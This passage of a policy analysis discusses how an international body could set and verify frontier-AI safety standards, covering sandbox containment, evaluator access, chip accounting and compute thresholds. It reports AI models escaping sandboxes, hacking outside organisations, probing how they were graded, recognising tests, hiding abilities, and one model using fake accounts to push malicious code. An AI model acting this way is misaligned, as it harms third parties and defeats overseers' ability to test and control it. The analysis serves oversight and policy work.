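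ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write voluntary technical standards together, follow a similar process, but national standards bodies vote instead of governments. Some of these bodies, including the American one, are private associations. A draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. The process often takes about three years. Unlike at ICAO, a state that ignores a standard doesn't have to explain why, but World Trade Organization rules push governments that regulate a product to start from an international standard if a suitable one exists.

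ISO and IEC published a standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. To meet it, an organisation must write AI policies, assess its risks and assign responsibilities, and it can hire an auditor to certify that it has done so. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. Its models still broke out of test environments in 2026, which did not obviously breach the standard because it does not specify how to build a sandbox.

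### What the institution could adopt now

The EU AI Act is the fullest existing text on safety standards for frontier models. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, try to provoke dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

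The Act describes these duties in a few lines. A Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the Commission in July 2025, gives the details. A developer can sign the Code and use it to show that it complies with the Act. Under the safety chapter, a developer writes down which risks it looks for and how much risk it will accept, then gives the EU's AI Office a report on each new model. It also brings in outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as when it has searched and found nobody qualified. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that they are committed to reassessing risks after serious incidents and adding safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. Meta refused to sign in 2025.

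The Code's requirements are almost entirely about process, and the developer proposes its own level of acceptable risk. An institution that used the text would have to decide whether to leave that choice with companies, which is easier to negotiate, or set the level itself.

Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. Late that month, the Commission sent questions about safety and security to more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones. By mid-October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

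Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, thinks the Act can deal with rogue AI systems. She told Reuters on 9 October that it covers a model's whole life and that lawmakers had allowed for new developments by requiring risk assessments, outside experts and continued monitoring (Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*, 2026). The EU also points to the penalties for breaching these duties, which *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (Digital Journal, 2026) describes as "massive fines or even bans".

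Some lawyers are less sure that the Act covers a model still in testing. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as "placing on the market", and several of the models that escaped had not been released. The Commission replies that the duties start with the main training run. It has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an escape in May, which suggests it does read the law that way. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin sees a practical weakness, because a company told to restrict a model can answer that it has fixed the problem or switched to a different model. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the powers are sufficient but wants the AI Office to have more staff expertise and political support to use them.

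*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes that Virkkunen has promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance. Seeking an agreement is compatible with supporting the Act, because the Act gives the Commission power over companies that want to sell in Europe. The Commission can do much less about a laboratory that tests a model in California and never offers it to Europeans, even if the model then breaks into a European company.

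The G7's Hiroshima reporting framework, which grew out of a voluntary 2023 code of conduct, is the closest thing to a common disclosure standard outside Europe. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, began inviting developers to answer a questionnaire on how they identify risks, test models and secure them. The OECD publishes the answers, and about twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The framework is still voluntary, the OECD does not audit the answers, and a developer could truthfully report that it does very little. Even so, the framework would give the institution a set of questions that competing companies have already agreed to answer.

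Companies' own safety frameworks contain the most technical detail. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish one that describes which dangerous abilities they test for and what precautions they take if a model has them. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish such a document, but each company still writes its own and can revise it. In September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House on safety measures. The accord is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

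Two proposals from before the Call would bring such material together. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested that the US government help launch a standards body to develop benchmarks for AI risk, according to SiliconANGLE. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) proposed that the UN's Global Dialogue work towards a Global Frontier AI Evaluation Framework with common tests, shared risk categories and disclosure rules. Norway, whose prime minister launched the Call eight months later, helped pay for the paper.

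### A containment standard for models that can hack

On 13 October 2026 some 400 scientists from 34 countries published *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). The signatories, who later numbered 420, include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and many specialists in computer security. In *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Riehl, 2026), David Lie of the University of Toronto says they drafted the letter because models were breaking out of their tests. The letter does not mention the Call. The scientists want a body that standardises good practice and keeps a record of failures. Headlines about a body to "enforce" standards, or an international "regulator", went beyond this proposal, much as headlines in September had gone beyond the Call.

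BNN Bloomberg's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed cases in which a model hacked an outside organisation. The scientists' main short-term remedy is airgapping, or disconnecting the computers from the internet. Their letter is only about a page long, so anyone turning it into a standard would have to add a lot.

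| Part of the standard | What the letter provides | What the drafters would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | "Cyber-capable" models | A test of which models count |
| Default setting | Airgapping at first | Whether a firewall is enough, or only separate cables and machines |
| Tests that need the internet | Best practices, which the new body would write | Which addresses the model may reach, and who approves it |
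| Permitted actions | A balance with the ability to predict what the model will do | What evidence of predictability a developer must show |
| After a failure | A report to the body, made public eventually | Deadlines, and how long details may stay secret |

Under such a standard, a laboratory's engineers might put the model on separate machines with copies of the software it is to attack and every other program it will need, so that nothing has to be brought in during the test. Before starting, they would try to reach an outside server from inside the sandbox, and they would go ahead only if every attempt failed. During the test, someone able to cut the power would watch a log that the model cannot alter. Afterwards, staff would check the results for hidden code before carrying them out on a drive.

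The check before the start matters because developers have been wrong about their sandboxes. As early as April 2026, several Claude models reached the internet from sandboxes Anthropic believed were sealed, and OpenAI's models were outside their sandbox for several days before the company noticed (Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*). A working airgap would probably have prevented both incidents. Google's Gemini model found information online and guessed passwords for the systems of three real companies, which it apparently took to be part of the exercise. To prevent this, Google would instead have needed a precise list of permitted targets and a technical block on everything else.

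The letter does not discuss how airgapping would affect outside evaluators, who often work over the internet. Under a strict airgap, they would have to travel to the developer's site or receive the weights, and sending out the weights creates a new risk of theft. A containment standard could therefore make independent evaluation, which the leaders also want, slower and more expensive.

The larger difficulty comes after testing. Customers want agents that can read websites and send email, so nobody can airgap most released models. The scientists accept this and want the international body to concentrate on methods that "allow for greater access outside the sandbox". Rules on how much freedom to give a connected model need an international body far more than a rule requiring disconnection does, but the body would have much less existing work to copy.

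By the time the letter appeared, Anthropic had already taken its internal evaluations offline until it could be sure of controlling its agents. Europa Press' *Más de 400 científicos de todo el mundo piden medidas más robustas* (2026) reports that OpenAI had temporarily paused the training of its most capable models after a series of incidents. So developers can adopt a strict containment rule within days, but they can drop it just as quickly, which is an argument for including it in a standard they don't control.

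### LeCun's view of the incidents

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta and now head of AMI Labs, blames the rogue agents on leaky sandboxes, which would make the incidents engineering failures, not signs of a deeper problem with AI (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). He has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Some security specialists make a related argument, that the incidents call for tighter oversight, not panic (Hall, 2026, *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*).

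Jeffrey Ladish, director of Palisade Research, which tests models' hacking abilities, disagrees. He said in ChinaTechNews.com's *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026) that OpenAI's models understood that the company did not want them to break out and hack another firm, "but they did it anyway". A better sandbox would have stopped them without changing what they were trying to do. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) look for a middle ground between the two sides in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. The open letter also takes a middle position, calling for both stronger sandboxes and more predictable models.

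Both LeCun's and Ladish's explanations of the break-ins support a containment standard. If LeCun is right, the cause was poor engineering, and engineering standards are the usual remedy. If Ladish is right, laboratories need the same standard, plus research into why the models behaved as they did. LeCun told an audience in Seoul on 12 October that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets (박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He was arguing against slowing AI down, but jets have had international safety standards for as long as they have carried passengers, so his comparison also supports the case for an ICAO-like body.

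### Whether the tests are good enough to standardise

A more general objection, which recent evidence supports, is that nobody yet knows how to evaluate frontier models well enough to write the method down. The hundreds of OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face did so to find out how an evaluation was grading them, according to Kapoor and Narayanan. A score means little if the model may know how it is graded. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked during safety tests that it seemed to be in a test, so good behaviour there may not carry over to ordinary use. InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026) reports that Virkkunen, despite her confidence in the AI Act, said in October that some models had become so powerful that evaluating them was getting harder.

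Unreliable tests are a serious problem for standards that limit results. If a standard forbids releasing any model that can carry out a certain attack, a faulty test will let dangerous models through or stop harmless ones. The problem is smaller for process standards, because an engineer can check whether a computer has a route to the internet without any theory of how the model works.

Aviation standards also came before the science was complete. ICAO adopted its first airworthiness standards in 1949, when engineers did not fully understand how repeated pressurisation weakens a metal cabin. British regulators certified the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, and in 1954 two Comets broke up in the air, after about 1,290 and 900 flights. A test cabin had survived more than 16,000 pressurisations, but investigators found that an earlier test at higher pressure had accidentally strengthened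 its metal, so the result greatly overstated how long cabins in service would last. Regulators then tightened the rules on metal fatigue. The Comet is a fair argument for starting with imperfect standards and revising them, but it also shows that passing a test can give false assurance of safety.

An early AI standard could require developers to disclose how they tested their models, without setting pass marks. They would state how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use, how long the testers worked and whether the model showed signs of recognising the test. EU regulators are already working on part of this through guidance on how companies should evaluate models and how much time to allow, and a scientific panel of 60 experts will contribute recommendations. Lists of tests would need expiry dates, because a hacking task that separates strong models from weak ones in 2026 may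 be too easy a year later. Requirements for isolation and record-keeping change more slowly, so the institution could keep them in a separate text and revise them at roughly ICAO's pace.

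## Verifying that companies and states meet the standards

Even a standard that only requires disclosure depends on someone outside the company checking whether the disclosures are true. The institution in the Call would "enable" this checking. Two days after the Call came out, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed systems to the Security Council that states could use to assess frontier models and verify commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The AI workers who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July had the narrower aim of being able to confirm that a slowdown was happening, as Fortune reported.

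Inspectors might have to establish that a company ran the tests it reports, that a model has the properties its developer claims, or that nobody is training a model in secret. They can check test reports against the company's records, and they can check claims about a model by testing it. For a secret training run, they would have neither records nor a model, so they would have to look for the chips and electricity it uses.

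### Whether a company ran the tests it reports

Suppose a developer reports that its new model failed 48 of 50 attempts to break into a test network. Inspectors would ask for the test settings and the transcripts, which record what the model read, wrote and did in each attempt. They would recount the failures, read some transcripts in full and repeat a few attempts themselves. If their findings match the report, they can conclude that the test took place and that the company counted correctly, but not that the test was any good or that the company didn't leave out another 50 attempts with worse results.

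Inspectors can use a hash to check that a company has not swapped one model for another. Before the test, the developer runs the model's weights through a program that produces the hash, a short string of characters that comes out differently if even one number in the file changes. Inspectors learn nothing about the weights from the hash, but they can later use it to confirm that a model is the one the company tested. Hashing each day's test logs would likewise let inspectors detect later changes to them, though it would not help if nobody kept a log.

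A company can miss incidents because it forgets some of its logs. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into outside organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while assembling files for METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and discovered a fourth break-in, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

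Inspectors who checked only the July list would have confirmed it, because everything on it was true. They would also struggle to read 9.2 million transcripts and would probably have to use an AI model too, preferably from a different developer.

Outside reviewers also catch ordinary mistakes. When METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research, it found that the company had miscounted a survey response. METR would probably have disagreed with the report if it had seen only the evidence in it. Checking only whether the tests took place can miss a weak argument of this kind.

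### Whether a model has the properties claimed for it

A model's failure to break into a server during a test tells evaluators much less about its abilities than a success would. In June METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit on the model's abilities quickly. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve, and METR could not set a limit. It still judged that the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks. Evaluators would need a negative finding of this sort to verify that a model meets a standard forbidding some ability, and METR's finding depended partly on trusting additional information from Anthropic, the model's developer.

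Evaluators' access varies a good deal. In September, METR had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 over the internet and could see the model's reasoning (METR 2026). Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. The agreement was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. METR had time to run only a few tests of its own.

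With deeper access, evaluators could also briefly train the model on a task to find out whether it has an ability it isn't showing. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested this method in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, using models they had trained to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the hidden ability without the password. However, the researchers had created this behavior themselves, and the ability might be harder to recover in a model that had learned to underperform in some other way.

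Claims about how a model will behave are even harder to verify. In the summer the UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between the institute and Anthropic over whether the training had improved or the models had noticed that they were being tested.

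Both teams had expert staff and close access, so inspectors from a new institution could easily end up in the same dispute. Anthropic acknowledges the problem in its August *Risk Report* (2026), which lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

Even a good evaluation covers only the model that the evaluators tested. A company could test one version and serve customers another, perhaps to save money. In November Anthropic and academic collaborators released FlashProve, a prototype that attaches a mathematical proof to a model's reply. The provider first publishes a hash-like commitment to its model's weights. The proof then shows that a model with those weights produced the reply, without revealing the weights.

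*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives figures for an open model with 400 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens, or fragments of words, takes up about 19 megabytes and can be checked in about 17 seconds. Producing the proof takes roughly 72 times the computing needed for an ordinary reply, and 94 times under heavy load. If a provider had to prove only one reply in 10,000, chosen at random after the replies had gone out, the proofs would add less than 1 percent to its computing. FlashProve can't show that the model is safe, and the team does not promise that its paper, formal proofs and running code all match.

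### METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, the tendency of its models to pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR's review, published on 20 October, is a useful test of independent evaluation because a capable evaluator examined a developer's most important safety claim and explained the terms under which it worked.

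*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based entirely on the company's internal version of the report. The reviewers ran no tests for it and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. After Anthropic commented, the reviewers changed some wording and improved part of their method, but did not change their conclusions.

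Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mostly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. That judgment will therefore soon be out of date, since each new model is more capable than the last.

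The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read only the public report would have been too confident in the monitoring and could not have known it. But the internal report was also Anthropic's own account, and the reviewers could not look for examples left out of both versions.

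METR has had better access on other occasions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), though they had to approve what it disclosed. In October Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, along with company computers and desks. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). The company granted all of this voluntarily and could presumably withdraw it, unless its home state made such access compulsory.

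Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, doubts that "verification" is the right word yet. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as they can.

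She is probably right about claims that a model is safe, but a claim that a company used no more than a stated amount of computing is precise enough to verify now.

### How much computing a declared run needs

A common approximation gives the computing needed to train a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and for those models the formula counts only the parameters in use.

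If a developer declares a model that uses a trillion parameters per token and trains on 100 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10¹² × 10¹⁴, or 6 × 10²⁶, operations. One of Nvidia's GB300 chips can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes they reach 40 percent of that rate, or 10¹⁵ operations a second. The run needs 6 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 6.9 million chip-days. Each chip draws about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the surrounding equipment.

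| GB300 chips | Power for computing equipment | Time for the declared run |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 megawatts | 694 days |
| 19,000 | 38 megawatts | 1 year |
| 100,000 | 200 megawatts | 69 days |
| 470,000 | 940 megawatts | 15 days |

The power in the last row is close to that of the largest site in operation. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates that Elon Musk's Colossus 2, in Memphis, had 946 megawatts of computing equipment in September. A developer in a race would want a site with at least a couple of hundred megawatts, and the few companies that own such sites are well known. A developer willing to accept a slower run could manage with about 40 megawatts, which many ordinary data centres have. Inspectors would have to decide how slow a secret run must be for them not to worry about it.

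The formula also gives them a first check on a declaration. If the developer says that 100,000 chips worked on the run for 140 days, about half of that computing is unexplained. The reason may be innocent, such as failed attempts or poor efficiency, but the developer should be able to show records of it.

The approximation covers training on a fixed body of text. Much of the later training of frontier models is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks repeatedly and the developer rewards success. Generating these attempts takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and the chips' activity looks much like it does when the model is answering customers. A developer could therefore claim that chips used for training were serving customers, and inspectors with only a chip count and an electricity bill would find it hard to disprove.

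### Looking for an undeclared run

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they need from the country under suspicion. Satellite images, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers need little or none. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and developers need the country's permission. The other two, checking a chip's location and having the chip report on its own use, need suitable hardware.

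Large AI data centres can already be monitored from a distance. Each needs rows of cooling units, its own substation and often gas turbines, all of which are visible from above. Epoch AI, a private research group, estimates the capacity of the biggest sites from satellite images, permits and company announcements, so intelligence agencies can presumably do better. Infrared images and grid data can also show whether a site is running. An inspector can conclude from this evidence that a site could train a frontier model, but not that it has, because a site serving millions of users looks just as busy.

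Chip accounting begins with the few makers of advanced chips. They would give each chip a serial number and report each sale, and owners would report where they installed or resold it. Inspectors would then visit sites and compare chips with the register. They would not have to check every chip. Suppose the register lists 500,000 and a secret run is using 20,000 of them, or 4 percent. If inspectors examine 74 chips at random, and the chips' own logs reveal what they were doing, the chance of picking at least one from the secret run is

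1 − 0.96⁷⁴ ≈ 95 percent

Sampling cannot detect the use of chips that were never registered. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Most of these chips were slower than a GB300. If all 140,000 matched Nvidia's older H100, which is about 40 percent as fast, and were gathered in one place, they could complete the example run in about four months. This is a worst case, because smuggled chips go to many buyers. But a register that began in 2027 would be missing an unknown number of chips from the start.

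### Signed logs and re-running part of a run

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed the first detailed scheme for checking what chips had been used for. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory, and the developer would keep enough records to prove how it had produced those weights. A snapshot that didn't match any declared training run would be evidence of a secret run. Inspectors would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up an untracked stock.

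Recent chips already have part of the technology that verification needs. Nvidia's data-centre chips leave the factory with a secret key, which they can use to sign a statement about the software they are running. Anyone with the matching public key can check that a genuine chip signed the statement and that nobody has altered it since. In December 2025 Nvidia also said it had built optional software to help customers confirm where their chips are. These features protect customers from hackers and dishonest cloud providers. Inspectors face a harder problem, because the company or state being inspected owns the building and can take the chips apart. In October 2025 academic researchers extracted secret keys from comparable Intel and AMD processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

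Re-running part of the training relies less on the chips' honesty. It would go roughly like this:

1. During training the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights at that moment, and gives inspectors its hash. It also hashes the code and the data, in the order in which the model receives them.
2. After the run, the inspectors choose some stretches between checkpoints at random.
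3. For each stretch they load the first checkpoint, run the same code on the same data, and compare the result with the next checkpoint.
4. If the two match, the declared code and data really did produce that stretch of the training.

Re-running a thousandth of the example run would take about 6,900 chip-days, or about a week on 1,000 chips. The results won't match the original exactly, because chips round numbers and order their sums slightly differently, so inspectors would have to agree on a tolerance. If the tolerance is too loose, a developer could hide small changes within it.

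*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a supplementary check that takes less computation. A model tends to do slightly better on text it has seen recently, so inspectors can compare checkpoints saved during training to see whether the declared data were in use at the time. The experiments used models far smaller than frontier models.

A successful re-run confirms the declared run, but another run may have taken place in the same building. In a year, 100,000 chips provide 36.5 million chip-days, and the example run accounts for 6.9 million. If the developer says it used the remaining 29.6 million to serve customers, inspectors need evidence of that too. They might repeat a random sample of customers' requests, or ask for proofs of the kind FlashProve produces. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026)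 suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Employees can often tell inspectors things they can't learn from hardware, such as why a company started a project or whether a manager told staff to leave something out of a report. Inspectors could interview engineers separately, without a manager in the room, and compare their accounts with each other and with the logs. Training a frontier model takes hundreds of people, and all of them would have to stay silent to keep a violation secret.

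Some channels for whistleblowers already exist. The 2025 California law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks also protects employees who report serious dangers, and the EU's AI Office opened a confidential reporting tool in November 2025. Such channels work best where a court would protect the employee. Staff in a secret state programme may face prison for talking, so inspectors can infer very little from a lack of reports. A tip can also be mistaken or malicious, so inspectors would use it to decide where to look and then seek other evidence.

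### Which methods are ready

Baker, Kulp and colleagues concluded in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI through six largely independent layers. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, including whistleblowers. The monitoring devices include sensors that measure physical signals such as power use, and taps on the cables between chips. Each layer can be imperfect because a cheater would have to defeat all of them at once. But in 2025 many of the devices did not exist or had not faced a serious attempt to break them.

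| Method | What it can establish | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator access | What a model did in tests, and what the company recorded | In use, on the developer's terms |
| Satellite and power observation | How large a site is and whether it is running | In use |
| Interviews and whistleblower channels | Hidden projects and false reports | In use in some countries |
| Chip register and site visits | How many chips a site holds | Feasible, but no international register exists |
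| Proofs of inference | Which model gave a reply | Prototype, too costly for every reply |
| Signed hardware logs | Which software a chip ran | Basic form on sale, not secure against the chip's owner |
| Taps and sensors on chips | Whether chips are training a model or serving users | Research, with years of development ahead |
| Re-running part of a run | Whether the declared data and code produced the model | Small experiments, with years of development ahead at frontier scale |

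The methods available now work well for finding large sites and checking a cooperative company. Most of the methods that could reveal cheating by an uncooperative state need years of work. New chips alone take two or three years to go from design to large-scale use in data centres, and millions of older chips without the new features would still be running. An agreement made in 2027 would have to start with the methods in the upper half of the table.

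### Trade secrets and state secrets

When evaluators get more access, they produce better findings, but they also see more that the company wants to hide. On 5 November METR published the results of a much deeper investigation into how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

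That concern is reasonable, because details of how a laboratory gets its models to do research are evidence of risk but would also help a competitor do the same. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Other scientists can check little of the reasoning behind either judgment, so they still have to trust METR. Cotra hoped that publishing evidence would avoid this.

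Redactions do less damage if the evaluator has seen everything and can tell the public how much is missing. In the November work, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR (2026) had earlier that year reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. It read the unredacted text, got answers to more than two dozen questions and judged the redactions against four criteria. The institution could make such terms standard for every evaluator. This would take few resources and require no inspectors.

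Governments also have national-security secrets to protect, because the same data centres may serve their armed forces and intelligence agencies. An enemy could use a foreign inspector's notes to choose what to attack, and a device that monitors chips for signs of secret training could also be used for spying. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers had proposed that exported chips should report their location. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Signed hardware logs would require the same governments to trust a similar feature in their chips.

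The institution could rely on national regulators and monitor them, as Belfield proposed. This protects secrets well, but it works poorly if a government is itself running a secret project. The institution could also use managed access, as chemical weapons inspectors already do. The host may cover equipment or switch off screens unrelated to the inspection, but it must then answer the inspectors' questions some other way.

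Researchers have also proposed a small, jointly guarded computing cluster for re-running parts of a declared training run. The developer would load its code, data and checkpoints, and the cluster would release only a short result, such as whether the checkpoints matched. Both sides would inspect the machines beforehand and post guards to stop anyone from removing a drive. Hosting the cluster would closely fit the Call's wording, because the institution would enable verification without reading anyone's secrets. It would first have to find chips that both sides trust. Beijing has already questioned Nvidia's chips, the obvious choice, and Washington is unlikely to accept Huawei's.

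## Capability thresholds and the convening of states

Verification can establish how large a training run was or how well a model did in a test. Under the Call, states would meet if such a finding showed that a model had crossed a capability threshold. Governments could set the threshold by training compute, test results or past incidents.

### Thresholds based on training compute

Legislators have mostly based thresholds on training compute, which a developer can estimate before training starts from the planned size of the model and its training data. Using compute also means nobody has to agree first on which abilities are dangerous. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching it or learning that it will, and then takes on the Act's heavier duties. California's SB 53, the 2025 law that requires published safety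 frameworks, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and reserves its strictest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

A developer that wastes half its computing on a bad design can cross either threshold with a mediocre model. Another can stay below the threshold by training a small model on a large one's answers, which passes on much of the large model's ability using little computing. Crossings can also be too frequent for each to justify a meeting. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the EU's threshold by mid-2025, a little over two years after GPT-4 came out. If each crossing had brought states together, they would have met about once a month, and ministers would soon have sent deputies instead of attending themselves.

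A fixed figure also weakens as developers learn to get more out of each operation. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every *h* months, then after *t* months

compute needed = original compute × 2^(−t/h)

| Time since the law set its figure | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 year | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
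| 2 years | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 years | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²³ |

Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in January 2026, when California's SB 53 came into force, would take a tenth as many by the spring of 2028. The later model would fall below the law's compute threshold, although it could do everything the earlier one could.

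The four-month column is only an illustration, but progress has probably sped up since the 2024 estimate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A METR staff member quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thinks efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research, and that compute is a poor basis for pacing it.

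Governments can revise the figure, but they would have to decide what it is for. They would have to raise it as training runs grow if it is meant to cover only the frontier. If it is meant to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, they would have to lower it as training becomes more efficient, which would bring in many more developers.

### Pretraining loss as an alternative

In November OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggested a measure that takes efficiency into account. During pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Its loss is its average error on text it has not seen:

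loss = −(1/N) × Σ log(probability the model gave to each correct token)

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by loss, also called log-perplexity, and base shared safety standards on it. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of about 1.39. At one half, the loss is 0.69. Developers could agree on common limits, and each could promise not to pass a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models.

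*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses OpenAI's own published figures for METR. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. If states needed three months to arrange a meeting, loss would fall as much in that time as it used to in 21 months.

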